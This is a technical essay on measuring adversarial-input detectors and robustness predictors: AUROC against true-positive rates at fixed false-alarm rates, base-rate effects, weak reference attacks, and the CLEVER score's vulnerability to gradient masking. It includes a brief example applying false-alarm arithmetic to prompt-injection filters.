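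Zhang and colleagues report a TPR and an FPR instead of relying on AUROC. When they retested Zhao and colleagues' detector on a vision transformer, it caught 89.5% of attacks and flagged 11.2% of ordinary images. Zhao and colleagues had reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.996 on ImageNet. The two results would be compatible even if the networks and attacks had been the same, because a score with an AUROC of 0.96 can easily miss a tenth of the attacks while flagging a tenth of the ordinary inputs.

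## The case for a fixed false-alarm rate

Operators usually choose a detector's threshold by how many false alarms the staff or users will tolerate. AUROC doesn't measure performance at that threshold, because it averages the TPR equally over every FPR from 0 to 100%. The part of the curve below 1% FPR can add at most 0.01 to the AUROC, while the part above 50% can add up to 0.5. An operator who can tolerate flagging one ordinary input in 100 would learn more from the TPR at an FPR of 1%.

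### Crossing curves

One hypothetical detector, A, scores 60% of attacks higher than every ordinary input but can't distinguish the other 40% from ordinary inputs at all. Another, B, scores 10% of ordinary inputs higher than every attack, but scores every attack higher than the other 90% of ordinary inputs.

| | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 20% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.80 | 60.4% | 62% | 68% |
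| Detector B | 0.90 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Detector B has the higher AUROC and is the better choice for anyone who can accept an FPR above 10%, but it detects no adversarial inputs when the FPR is below 10%.

B's operator can improve on this a little by randomising. Axelsson (2000) points out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a study of alarms for computer break-ins, that choosing at random between two thresholds can reach any point on the straight line between their points on the ROC curve. If B's operator applies the 10% threshold to a random tenth of inputs and flags none of the rest, B flags 1% of ordinary inputs and catches 10% of attacks. Randomising raises B's AUROC to 0.95, but A still catches six times as many attacks at 1% FPR.

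How much does a high AUROC guarantee? Since the curve never falls, a detector with AUROC a must have, at an FPR of f,

$$\mathrm{TPR}(f)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{1-a}{f}$$

An AUROC of 0.99 therefore guarantees a TPR of at least 80% at 5% FPR, but it guarantees no TPR above zero at 1% FPR. Guaranteeing a TPR of 90% requires an AUROC of 0.999 at 1% FPR and 0.9999 at 0.1% FPR. Most real curves are much better than this worst case, but AUROC alone can't show which ones are.

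Crossing curves are common in practice. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, explains that researchers mostly compare classifiers of similar quality, often successive versions of the same one. Such classifiers have similar curves, which are unlikely to stay in the same order at every point. He cites a comparison on ten datasets, only one of which had a single classifier that was best at every threshold.

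### When attacks are rare

A low FPR matters most when nearly all inputs are ordinary. If a share π of inputs are attacks, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\cdot\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\cdot\mathrm{FPR}}$$

On a test with equal numbers of manipulated and ordinary inputs, a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% has a precision of 95%. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the same detector run on a million inputs catches 950 of the 1,000 attacks and flags 49,950 ordinary inputs, so about 98% of its alarms are false.

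| FPR (TPR always 95%) | Real alarms per million inputs | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90.5% |

In the first row, catching the remaining 50 attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Halving the FPR would nearly double that share. As a rule of thumb, about half the alarms are real when the FPR equals the share of inputs that are attacks.

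Axelsson calculated what share of alarms would be real on a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and has two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Only two records in 100,000 then belong to an attack. Even if the detector caught every break-in, it would need an FPR of one in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic TPR of 70%, 58% would be real at the same FPR. At an FPR of one in 1,000, there would be 100 false alarms a day (he counts ten records as one event), and about 2% of alarms would be real. At that rate, he writes, "no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He had no experiments on how network staff respond to false alarms, but he cites studies of control rooms in power stations and factories that suggest operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

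He then compared published tests of intrusion detectors with a target of 70% TPR at an FPR of one in 100,000. Several detectors had an FPR 10 to 1,000 times too high. Those that looked for unusual behaviour all missed the target by at least a factor of ten, while some that had learned the patterns of known attacks came close.

The detectors of adversarial images in the previous section are much further from a usable false-alarm rate. In Zhang and colleagues' retest, Zhao and colleagues' detector flagged 11.2% of ordinary images. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, it would raise about 125 false alarms for every attack it caught.

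The same arithmetic applies to filters that screen text for prompt injection, instructions an attacker has hidden in text that a language model will read. Suppose an assistant reads 50 web pages to complete a task and a filter checks each page. If the filter's errors are independent, an FPR of 1% per page means a false alarm in about 39% of harmless tasks, and an FPR of 0.1% means one in about 5% of them. An FPR is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what counts as one input and how many inputs a user generates.

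This argument is weaker where an alarm causes little trouble. A face-recognition gate that responds to an alarm by asking for a second proof of identity can perhaps stop one honest visitor in 20 without much harm, even if nearly every alarm is false. The share of inputs that are attacks is also usually a guess, as Axelsson admits about his own figure, and an attacker can raise it by sending more. TPR and FPR don't depend on that share, so a paper can report them and each operator can apply their own estimate.

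### Detectors measured both ways

A few studies report both AUROC and the TPR at a fixed FPR. In *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image*, Kiani, Awan and colleagues (2021) built a detector called Argos, which redraws parts of an image to fit the class the classifier assigned. If an attack makes the classifier read a "road work" sign as something else, the redrawn parts clash with the original. They compared Argos with two earlier detectors on three image datasets, using six kinds of attack at various strengths.

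| Detector | Average AUROC | Average TPR at 5% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Argos | 0.934 | 80.7% |
| PixelDefend | 0.886 | 67.4% |
| I-Defender | 0.765 | 37.7% |

The two measures rank the detectors in the same order but differ on how far apart they are. PixelDefend's AUROC of 0.886 looks close to Argos's 0.934, yet PixelDefend misses about a third of attacks and Argos about a fifth. Kiani and colleagues also count the settings in which a detector catches fewer than half of the attacks, and find 4 for Argos, 12 for PixelDefend and 23 for I-Defender. This count is useful to an operator and can't be worked out from AUROCs. None of the three detectors would suit a system where attacks are rare and people check the alarms, because with one attack in 1,000 inputs, even Argos would raise about 62 false alarms for each real one.

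Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, tested four detectors whose job is to recognise pictures made by AI, so here the positives are AI-generated pictures and the negatives are real photographs. They chose AUROC as their main measure and added the TPR at 5% FPR and the accuracy at a threshold of 0.5. These are the averages over three datasets before any attack:

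| Detector | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR | Accuracy at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 0.914 | 65.9% | 80.9% |
| DRCT-CLIP | 0.877 | 61.1% | 76.5% |
| DRCT-ConvB | 0.856 | 51.6% | 75.1% |
| Corvi | 0.854 | 60.1% | 70.7% |

DRCT-ConvB and Corvi have nearly the same AUROC, but Corvi detects 8.5 points more of the AI-generated pictures at 5% FPR. Corvi still has the lowest accuracy of the four because 0.5 is a bad threshold for its scores. At the threshold that gives 5% FPR, its accuracy would be about 78%.

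The measures also differ on how much damage an attack does. One attack sends a limited number of queries to the detector and uses the responses to adjust the picture. Against Corvi, this attack raises AUROC slightly, from 0.854 to 0.864, but lowers the TPR at 5% FPR from 60.1% to 53.6%. The measures also differ on unattacked pictures that Mavali and colleagues blurred, shrank, compressed and added noise to. DRCT-ConvB's AUROC on these is 0.468, which is worse than guessing, but at 5% FPR the detector still catches 12.8% of AI-generated pictures, where guessing would catch 5%.

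The largest gap comes from HIVE, a commercial detector. An attack with perturbations of up to 8/255 reduced its TPR at 5% FPR from 99% to 30%. The drop in its average AUROC, from 0.989 to 0.766, might look moderate on its own.

### The same argument in privacy research

Researchers who study privacy attacks have gone furthest in replacing AUROC. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to tell whether a particular example, such as a patient's record, was in a model's training data. Here the attacker runs the detector, and the positives are the examples that were in the training data (the members).

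In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Their average accuracy is the same, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy, even though its AUROC is barely above 0.5.

They found the same thing in real attacks. The simplest attack labels an example a member if the model's error on it is low. On a CIFAR-10 model, it is right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest error, where its confidence is highest, it is right only 48% of the time, and its TPR is no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. Some images are easy, and the model has low error on them whether or not it was trained on them. The attack is good at recognising non-members, since an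 image with a very high error was almost certainly not in the training data.

The better attacks therefore train additional models, some with each example and some without it, to estimate how much error to expect on that example. The table gives results for a CIFAR-100 model, with accuracy measured on equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Attack | Accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
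| Threshold on the error | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Error adjusted for each example's difficulty | 69.1% | 7.4% |
| Confident guesses on unusual examples only | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| Likelihood ratio for each example (the paper's own) | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The first attack is much more accurate than the second and third, but it identifies no one at a low FPR. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or lower, and the field seems to have followed them. *LeakBoost* (2026), which presents a newer attack of this kind, describes that measure as the convention and reports the full AUROC only for comparison with older work.

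This reasoning applies only partly to attack detectors. A privacy attacker succeeds by exposing a few people reliably, so a TPR of 7% at 0.1% FPR is a serious result. An attack detector with those figures would miss 93% of attacks. Its operator needs a low FPR because ordinary inputs are so numerous, but also needs a high TPR.

### Hand's formal objection

Apart from the problem of crossing curves, Hand has a deeper complaint about AUROC. Let c be the cost of missing an attack and 1 − c the cost of a false alarm, scaled so that they add up to 1. With a share π of attacks, the average cost per input at threshold t is

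$$L(t)=c\,\pi\,\bigl(1-\mathrm{TPR}(t)\bigr)+(1-c)(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}(t)$$

For each c, some threshold minimizes this cost. Someone who doesn't know c can average the minimum cost over the values of c they consider plausible. Hand shows that this average equals 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) if the weight given to each value of c comes from the detector's own scores. AUROC therefore judges two detectors with different scores under different assumptions about what a mistake costs, which Hand compares to measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person. The assumptions should be the same for both, because the cost of a missed attack doesn't depend on which detector missed it.

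The two invented detectors show how strange these weights can be. Suppose there are equal numbers of attacks and ordinary inputs, and B's operator can randomise. For A, AUROC then puts 70% of the weight on a missed attack being exactly 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm, and 30% on a missed attack doing no harm. For B, it puts 55% on a missed attack being a tenth as bad as a false alarm, and 45% on false alarms doing no harm. Nobody comparing the two would choose either set of assumptions, and there is even less reason to use a different set for each detector.

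Hand's remedy, the H measure, averages every classifier's performance over the same distribution of relative weights for missed attacks and false alarms. His original default distribution peaks where the two weights are equal. That suits rare attacks badly, because with equal weights a detector should flag an input only when it is more likely than not to be an attack, and many detectors would then flag almost nothing.

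Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, reply that the problem comes from assuming that the operator always finds the best threshold. They instead treat all values of c as equally likely and set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen input. Under these assumptions, which are the same for every classifier, the expected cost falls linearly as AUROC rises. Assuming the best threshold is optimistic, as the badly placed threshold of Sterneck and colleagues' detector shows, but choosing one at random in this way is hardly more realistic.

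Both sides accept that AUROC reliably measures how well a score orders pairs of inputs. They disagree about whether it also measures the quality of decisions when the relative harm of false alarms and missed detections is unknown. An operator with a fixed limit on false alarms does not need to resolve this dispute, because the limit already determines the threshold.

### The area under part of the curve

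A compromise is to measure the area only up to the highest FPR that anyone would accept, β. A perfect detector has a partial area of β and a random one has β²/2, so the raw numbers are hard to read. *pROC*, a software package for ROC curves, offers a rescaling due to McClish that gives 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for a random one, whatever the range:

$$\text{standardised partial area}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{pAUC}-\beta^2/2}{\beta-\beta^2/2}\right)$$

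Up to an FPR of 10%, detector A scores 0.80 and detector B (without randomising) scores 0.47, which is the order an operator who can tolerate few false alarms would want. But someone still has to choose the upper limit, β, and the order depends on it: A is ahead for every β up to about 29%, and B is ahead beyond that. Even within the accepted range, the area is an average, so it can hide a difference at the FPR that matters. According to *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, McClish compared two ROC curves for reading CT scans and found a significant difference at an FPR of exactly 10%, but none in the area from 0 to 10%. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of partial areas may lack statistical power and can depend strongly on the chosen range.

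*LeakBoost* uses the partial area under the ROC curve as a main measure alongside the TPR at low FPR, on the grounds that the area is more stable than a single point on the curve. That is a fair reason when a study has few negatives.

### How many ordinary inputs a test needs

The main practical difficulty with a low FPR is measuring it, which takes many ordinary inputs. At an FPR of 0.1%, a test on 1,000 ordinary inputs produces one false alarm on average. The table shows what a researcher can conclude after seeing exactly the expected number of false alarms.

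| Ordinary inputs tested | False alarms seen | 95% interval for the true FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.003% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.08% to 0.12% |

The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so ten of them determine the threshold for a 0.1% FPR. If the TPR changes quickly around that threshold, replacing a few unusual photographs could change the measured TPR a lot. A researcher who only wants to show that the FPR is below 0.1% needs about 3,000 ordinary inputs with no false alarms. Showing that it is below Axelsson's one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 such inputs.

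These numbers help explain why papers on image detectors so often report nothing below 5% FPR. Mavali and colleagues had 250 real photographs per dataset, so 12 or 13 lie above the threshold for 5% FPR. That is also a reason for caution about Corvi's 8.5-point lead over DRCT-ConvB. The lead is larger than one would expect from chance in the choice of the 750 AI-generated pictures, but the two thresholds depend on very few photographs. AUROC uses every pair of inputs and is much steadier on a test of this size. If a study has a few hundred ordinary inputs, its AUROC may be the only figure worth comparing, even though it isn't the one an operator needs.

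### Choosing the point, the inputs and the threshold

Reporting a single operating point also makes it easier to pick one that favors the detector. Someone promoting detector B could report its TPR of 100% at 11% FPR and omit its TPR at 9%. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for the full ROC curve as well, with the FPR on a logarithmic axis, so that the range from 0.01% to 0.1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%. The curve also helps operators who can tolerate a different false-alarm rate from the one the researchers assumed.

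The choice of ordinary inputs matters just as much, because the FPR depends on them as well as on the detector. Axelsson suspected that the low false-alarm rates in a large American test of intrusion detectors were partly due to its background traffic, which stayed the same between training and testing while the attacks changed. Kiani and colleagues say that ordinary images the classifier gets wrong are outside the scope of their detector, Argos. On their hardest dataset, the classifier gets 26% of images wrong. Argos looks for a mismatch between an image and its assigned class, so it will flag some of these too. An operator may welcome such alarms because the classification is wrong, but somebody still has to check them.

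Finally, a TPR "at 5% FPR" is measured at a threshold that researchers usually set from the test scores after the attack, whereas a deployed detector keeps the threshold it had before. Mavali and colleagues also attacked the real photographs, trying to make them look AI-generated, so their 5% FPR is the share of these manipulated photographs that were wrongly flagged. On their dataset of the most lifelike pictures, HIVE caught 30% of the attacked AI-generated ones at that FPR. At the threshold the company recommends to customers, it caught 82% of them but also flagged about 31% of the attacked photographs.

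## What a weak reference attack does to each measure

Rank correlation, absolute error and AUROC all use the reference attack's results as ground truth. If the attack misses adversarial examples, those misses distort each measure differently, and the worse of two predictors can score better.

### Two predictors, two attacks

Suppose two predictors, P and Q, estimate the robust accuracy of six models, and a researcher checks the estimates first against a weak attack and then against a strong one. All figures are invented percentages.

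| Model | Weak attack | Strong attack | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 58 | 62 | 80 |
| B | 56 | 30 | 55 | 52 |
| C | 52 | 50 | 50 | 72 |
| D | 45 | 44 | 46 | 66 |
| E | 41 | 39 | 40 | 61 |
| F | 34 | 33 | 35 | 55 |

The weak and strong attacks give nearly the same accuracy on five models, but model B's accuracy is 56% under the weak attack and only 30% under the strong one. For AUROC, models with less than 40% robust accuracy are the positives, and a lower prediction counts as a higher score.

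| Measure | P, weak attack | Q, weak attack | P, strong attack | Q, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 1 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 1 |
| MAE (points) | 1.3 | 17.7 | 5.7 | 22 |
| Mean signed error | 0 | +16.3 | +5.7 | +22 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 1 |

Against the weak attack, P scores better than Q on every measure. Against the strong attack, Q ranks the models perfectly, but P still has the smaller MAE. Most of P's error comes from one model, B, whose robust accuracy it overestimates by 25 points, so anyone who requires 50% robust accuracy and relies on P would deploy B.

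Q is 22 points too high on every model, so subtracting 22 would make it exact. A researcher who has only the weak attack would measure Q's mean signed error as 16.3 points and subtract that instead, which would leave Q 5.7 points too high on every model. The weak attack overestimates robust accuracy by the same 5.7 points on average, so fitting a score to a weak attack leaves the attack's average error in the predictions.

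The AUROCs change because the labels change. Only F is below the 40% threshold under the weak attack, but B, E and F are all below it under the strong one. E crosses the threshold with a drop of two points, from 41% to 39%.

The strong attack's results are also only upper bounds, so a still stronger attack could change the verdict again.

### An error in one direction

Sampling noise makes some reference values too high and others too low, but a failed search for adversarial examples can only make a model look more robust. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, describe the risk measured with any one attack as "biased downwards" from the true risk. They call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack. Write yᵢ for model i's robust accuracy and yᵢ + bᵢ for its accuracy under the attack, where bᵢ is never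 negative. Then, with b̄ as the average of the bᵢ,

$$\text{measured signed error}=\text{true signed error}-\bar b$$

A weak attack therefore always makes a predictor's overestimation, the dangerous kind of error, look smaller than it is. The MAE can rise or fall, but by no more than b̄.

The error b affects rank correlation only if it varies between models, because a constant error leaves their order unchanged. Two models swap places only if their values of b differ by more than the true gap between them. AUROC with a fixed threshold is more fragile, because even a constant error can move some models across the threshold.

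In practice, b can vary enormously. Uesato and colleagues re-evaluated several published defences with stronger attacks. PixelDefend, which cleans up an image before classifying it, had kept 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack built on an undefended copy of the network. A network with adversarial training had kept 47% against a direct attack. The new attack reduced PixelDefend's accuracy to about 10% and barely changed the adversarially trained network's, so the ranking of the two defences reversed.

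Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, attacked 25 CIFAR-10 networks, including 11 published defences, with several methods at ε = 8/255. For nine of the published defences, accuracy under a 25-step PGD attack is 1 to 8 points higher than under AutoAttack. For the other two, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, it is 34.5 and 28.5 points higher. These two rank first and second under PGD, but share ninth place under AutoAttack. Spearman's ρ between the two attacks' orders is 0.91 for the nine defences and 0.22 for all eleven. A predictor that matched AutoAttack's order exactly would therefore look almost worthless in a validation against PGD. (The printed accuracies are all multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 test images, so the order among the nine is uncertain. The two large gaps are far too big to be chance.)

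Such gaps are most likely in new defences. Carlini and colleagues, in their guide to evaluating defences, say that most papers proposing one "are quickly shown to be incorrect". Plain adversarial training has held up better. When Uesato and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained network without using gradients, the attack succeeded on only 0.2% of images that PGD had missed. They call this evidence far from conclusive, but it suggests that a weak reference attack does less damage when a comparison includes only adversarially trained networks.

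### Mislabelled inputs

In a test of a vulnerability predictor, suppose that a share c of the inputs labelled "robust" are really vulnerable, and that the attack missed them at random. When AUROC compares an input from the vulnerable class with one of these, it compares two vulnerable inputs, so the first wins half the time. If the true AUROC is A, the measured one is

$$A_{\text{measured}}=(1-c)\,A+\frac c2$$

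With c = 0.2, a true AUROC of 0.95 falls to 0.86, and even a perfect predictor gets only 0.90. The error is larger for the false positive rate at 95% TPR, which rises from a true 25% to 39%, because the predictor flags 95% of the mislabelled inputs and these count as false alarms.

The share c depends on the model as well as the attack. If a share v of inputs are vulnerable and the attack misses a share m of those,

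$$c=\frac{mv}{mv+1-v}$$

If an attack misses one vulnerable input in ten, then c, the share of inputs labeled robust that are actually vulnerable, is 2% when 20% of all inputs are vulnerable and 29% when 80% are. In the second case, a true AUROC of 0.95 is measured as 0.82. A comparison of the same predictor on a robust and a fragile model could therefore show a difference caused entirely by wrong labels.

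In Ngnawé and colleagues' study, the logit margin had an AUROC of only 0.83 on the model XU80, perhaps because the FAB attack works less well against a model whose training used FAB. By the formula, a true AUROC of 0.97 would fall to 0.83 if about 30% of the images that FAB labelled robust were in fact vulnerable. That error rate seems too high for FAB, so the logit margin probably does order this model's images badly.

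But attacks don't usually miss inputs at random. In an invented example, ten images each get a score that should be higher if the image is vulnerable. The five vulnerable images score 9, 8, 7, 3 and 2, and the five robust ones score 6, 5, 4, 1 and 0.

| Vulnerable images that the attack misses | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.76 |
| Any two, at random | 0.69 on average |
| Those scoring 9 and 8 | 0.43 |
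| Those scoring 3 and 2 | 1.00 |

In the last row, the attack misses exactly the two images that the predictor wrongly rates as safer than some robust ones. The predictor's mistakes then count as correct, and its AUROC rises from 0.76 to 1. Something like this could easily happen with the logit margin. An attack with a limited number of steps is most likely to run out of steps on the images where the gap between the top two logits is largest, which are the images that the logit margin rates as safe.

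P's overestimate of model B's robustness in the first example is the same problem at the level of whole models. P looked perfect when compared with the weak attack because both overestimated B's robustness by nearly the same amount. More data would not reveal the error, because the two estimates would still agree. Such shared errors are especially likely when the predictor and the attack depend on the same property of the network, which for many of them is the gradient.

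### CLEVER

The best-documented case is CLEVER, a score that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed to be independent of any attack. For an image x₀ that the network assigns to class c, let g(x) be the network's output for c minus its output for a rival class j. An attacker who wants class j has to bring g down to zero. If g can change by at most L per unit of distance, the attacker needs a perturbation of at least

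$$\frac{g(x_0)}{L},\qquad L=\max_{\|x-x_0\|_p\le R}\|\nabla g(x)\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

L is called the local Lipschitz constant. If the gap is 6 and L is 3, no perturbation smaller than 2 can succeed. The bound holds only within the radius R, so Weng and colleagues cap the score at R. For an untargeted attack, they take the smallest score over all other classes.

The bound is a theorem, but finding L means finding the steepest point in a region with thousands of dimensions. CLEVER estimates L by sampling:

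1. Pick 1,024 random points within distance R of the image, compute the size of the gradient at each, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve with a finite upper end, to the 500 maxima.
4. Use the upper end of the curve as L.

The third step relies on extreme value theory. If the maxima of large samples converge to a stable distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family applies here because the gradient can't grow without limit. Weng and colleagues found the fit acceptable for at least 93% of images in every setting they tested. But a good fit to the sampled maxima doesn't show that the estimated upper end is right, because the samples can miss a steep region entirely.

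Sampling can easily miss such regions. Weng and colleagues set R = 5 and describe the sampling as uniform. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and in that many dimensions almost all the volume of an L2 ball is near its surface. Practically every sampled point is therefore more than 4.9 away from the image, whereas the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded at average distances below 0.3.

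If the estimate of L is too low, the CLEVER score is too high and can exceed the true margin. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which has the same two lead authors as the CLEVER paper, calls the score an estimated lower bound "without certificates". It proposes Fast-Lip, which computes an upper bound on L, so the resulting lower bound on the margin is guaranteed but often loose.

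### How Weng and colleagues validated it

CLEVER was compared with the distances that two attacks, Carlini-Wagner and a repeated version of FGSM, found on 11 networks. Both attacks succeeded on every image, so a valid lower bound on the smallest adversarial distance can never exceed the distances they found.

In the targeted L2 tests, the average CLEVER score is above the average Carlini-Wagner distance in 5 of the 33 comparisons. These are the worst cases for each of the three networks involved:

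| Network | Target class | CLEVER | Carlini-Wagner distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | Least likely | 3.312 | 2.349 |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | Second most likely | 1.383 | 1.128 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Second most likely | 0.599 | 0.262 |

A score that exceeds the attack distance is too high, whether the attack was strong or weak. On Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, this happens for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target class. On the other two ImageNet networks, it happens for at most 4%. Weng and colleagues say the excess on Inception-v3 is fairly small.

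The bounded-ReLU defence caps the output of each unit, and a unit at its cap has a gradient of zero. Adding this defence to the MNIST network raised the least-likely-target score from 1.257 to 3.312, while the attack distance fell slightly, from 2.377 to 2.349. Weng and colleagues read the higher score as a sign that the defence worked, but it could equally mean that the sampling missed the steep regions because units were capped.

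Pooling MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks makes CLEVER look better at ranking robustness than it is. Across eight networks, the published averages for untargeted L2 attacks give a rank correlation of ρ = 0.90 between CLEVER scores and Carlini-Wagner distances. Much of that correlation arises because every MNIST network has larger margins than every CIFAR-10 network. Within each dataset, ρ is 0.4 for MNIST and 0.8 for CIFAR-10, with only four networks in each.

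Weng and colleagues also use the comparison to judge the attack. Because most of the attack distances are only slightly above the scores, they conclude that the Carlini-Wagner attack is close to the best possible. But the attack and the score both depend on the network's gradients, so they may fail for the same reasons, which makes it unsound to use them to support each other.

*Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) provides a check that doesn't use attacks. Its algorithm finds L exactly, but only for very small networks. On networks that tell handwritten 1s from 7s, CLEVER's estimate of L was 37% too low on average, which would make the score about 59% too high. Using the largest sampled gradient as the estimate made it 42% too low, so the extreme value theory corrected little of the shortfall. On networks trained on artificial data, CLEVER's estimate was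 28% too high. Fast-Lip overestimated L by 63% on the handwritten-digit networks and by 388% on the artificial-data networks.

CLEVER has nevertheless remained part of the literature: *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still sets out the method.

### Goodfellow's staircase

The main objection came from Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*. Take an ordinary, undefended network and put a staircase function in front of it that rounds every pixel value up to the next of c levels:

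$$h(x)=\frac{\lceil cx\rceil}{c}$$

With c = 255, the staircase doesn't change images stored in the usual 8-bit format, because their pixels already sit on its levels. The network is as easy to fool as before. But the staircase is flat except at the edges of its steps, so the gradient is zero at practically every point. The half a million gradients CLEVER samples are all zero, so it gives the network the highest possible score.

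PGD also fails on this network because a zero gradient gives it no direction to move in. Researchers who validated CLEVER against PGD would find that both rate the network as highly robust, and would count this agreement as a success for CLEVER. An attack that doesn't use gradients, such as Square Attack, could still expose the error.

CLEVER's theorem covers only functions with a finite L, and a staircase's jumps make L infinite. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp, which makes L finite but enormous. If the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will almost certainly miss them. With 512,000 samples of 3,072 pixel values each, the ramps can fill only about six trillionths of each step if the samples are to have a 99% chance of missing them all. The example refutes the claim that CLEVER gives a lower bound, but such a network would not arise by accident.

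Goodfellow also points out that computers round numbers, so the gradient of a nearly saturated unit can round to exactly zero. This can happen without anyone intending it, and CLEVER doesn't detect it, so a user can't tell from a high score whether the network is robust or the gradients have vanished.

### What the reply covers

CLEVER's designers replied in the same year. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, say that the concerns "can be safely eliminated" with a technique called BPDA (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation), which other researchers had developed to attack defences of this kind. A staircase changes its input only slightly, so h(x) ≈ x. BPDA runs the image through the staircase as usual, but ignores the staircase when computing the gradient:

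$$\nabla_x f(h(x))\approx\nabla_z f(z)\Big|_{z=h(x)}$$

The test used a 121-layer ImageNet network with two input transformations, JPEG compression and a reduction from 8 to 3 bits per colour channel. With BPDA, the scores were 19% to 28% lower than for the network alone, so the transformations did not produce falsely high scores.

This handles the staircase Goodfellow described, if the user knows it is there. Goodfellow had already written that a user who is aware of the problem might get reasonable estimates by removing the staircase. The harder problem is a failure that nobody notices, which the experiment did not test because both transformations were known in advance. Weng and colleagues implicitly accept this limit, describing CLEVER as a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input and saying that it gives reasonable scores "unless backpropagation fails".

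Their other arguments cover fewer cases than they suggest. They compute CLEVER from the logits, which avoids saturation in the final step that turns logits into probabilities, but units deeper in the network can still saturate. They sample many points around the image, which helps if the gradients are useless only very close to it, but a staircase function is flat everywhere. They also attribute part of Goodfellow's concern to attackers who estimate gradients from the network's outputs, but his argument doesn't depend on such estimates, because the exact gradient of a staircase function is also zero.

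With BPDA, the score also stops being a lower bound. Reducing a channel to 3 bits leaves eight levels, 32 apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Raising a pixel from 31 to 32 moves it up a whole level, so the attacker's change of 1 reaches the network as a change of 32. The BPDA score reflects how sharply the network responds to its own input, but not how much the transformation can magnify the attacker's change. It may still be a good estimate of the network's robustness without the transformation, which Weng and colleagues call intrinsic robustness. But it guarantees nothing about the combined system an attacker would face, and they report no separate attack distances for the transformed networks to check the score against.

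The paper's other extension adds the curvature of g, also estimated by sampling, to the bound. This doesn't help with a staircase function, because its steps have no curvature either.

### Measuring gradient masking directly

If masked gradients can mislead both the predictor and the attack, it would help to detect the masking itself, and some warning signs are easy to check. An attack with no limit on the perturbation should always succeed, because it can replace the image completely. When Gomes ran PGD without a limit, accuracy fell to zero on every network except Adversarial Interpolation, which kept 4%. A black-box attack should also do no better than a white-box one. Square Attack beat PGD in Song and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests of RDI, which was a warning sign, although PGD's short steps probably explain it.

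However, passing one of these checks proves little. Unlimited PGD reduced Feature Scatter's accuracy to zero, and a gradient-free attack left both suspect defences with at least 67% accuracy, compared with 39% under AutoAttack.

Gomes wanted a graded measure and tried five, of which two worked best. One compares the direction of FGSM's single step with the overall direction of PGD after ten steps. The other compares the perturbations from consecutive PGD steps. If the gradient at the image is informative, the directions should be similar. Their cosine similarity is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

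Gomes identified six of the 22 defended networks as masking their gradients. The clearest case was a network trained on FGSM attacks with ε = 16/255, which classified 71% of clean images correctly, 77% under FGSM, and none under PGD or AutoAttack. On the first measure, the six networks have similarities between 0.07 and 0.48, and the other 16 between 0.58 and 0.79. The second measure also separates the two groups completely.

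The measures work less well as a general test for masking. Two of the three undefended networks have similarities of about 0.07, as low as the worst cases of masking, so a low value can also come from an undefended network. Gomes adds that the values depend on the architecture, so each architecture needs a robust network as a benchmark.

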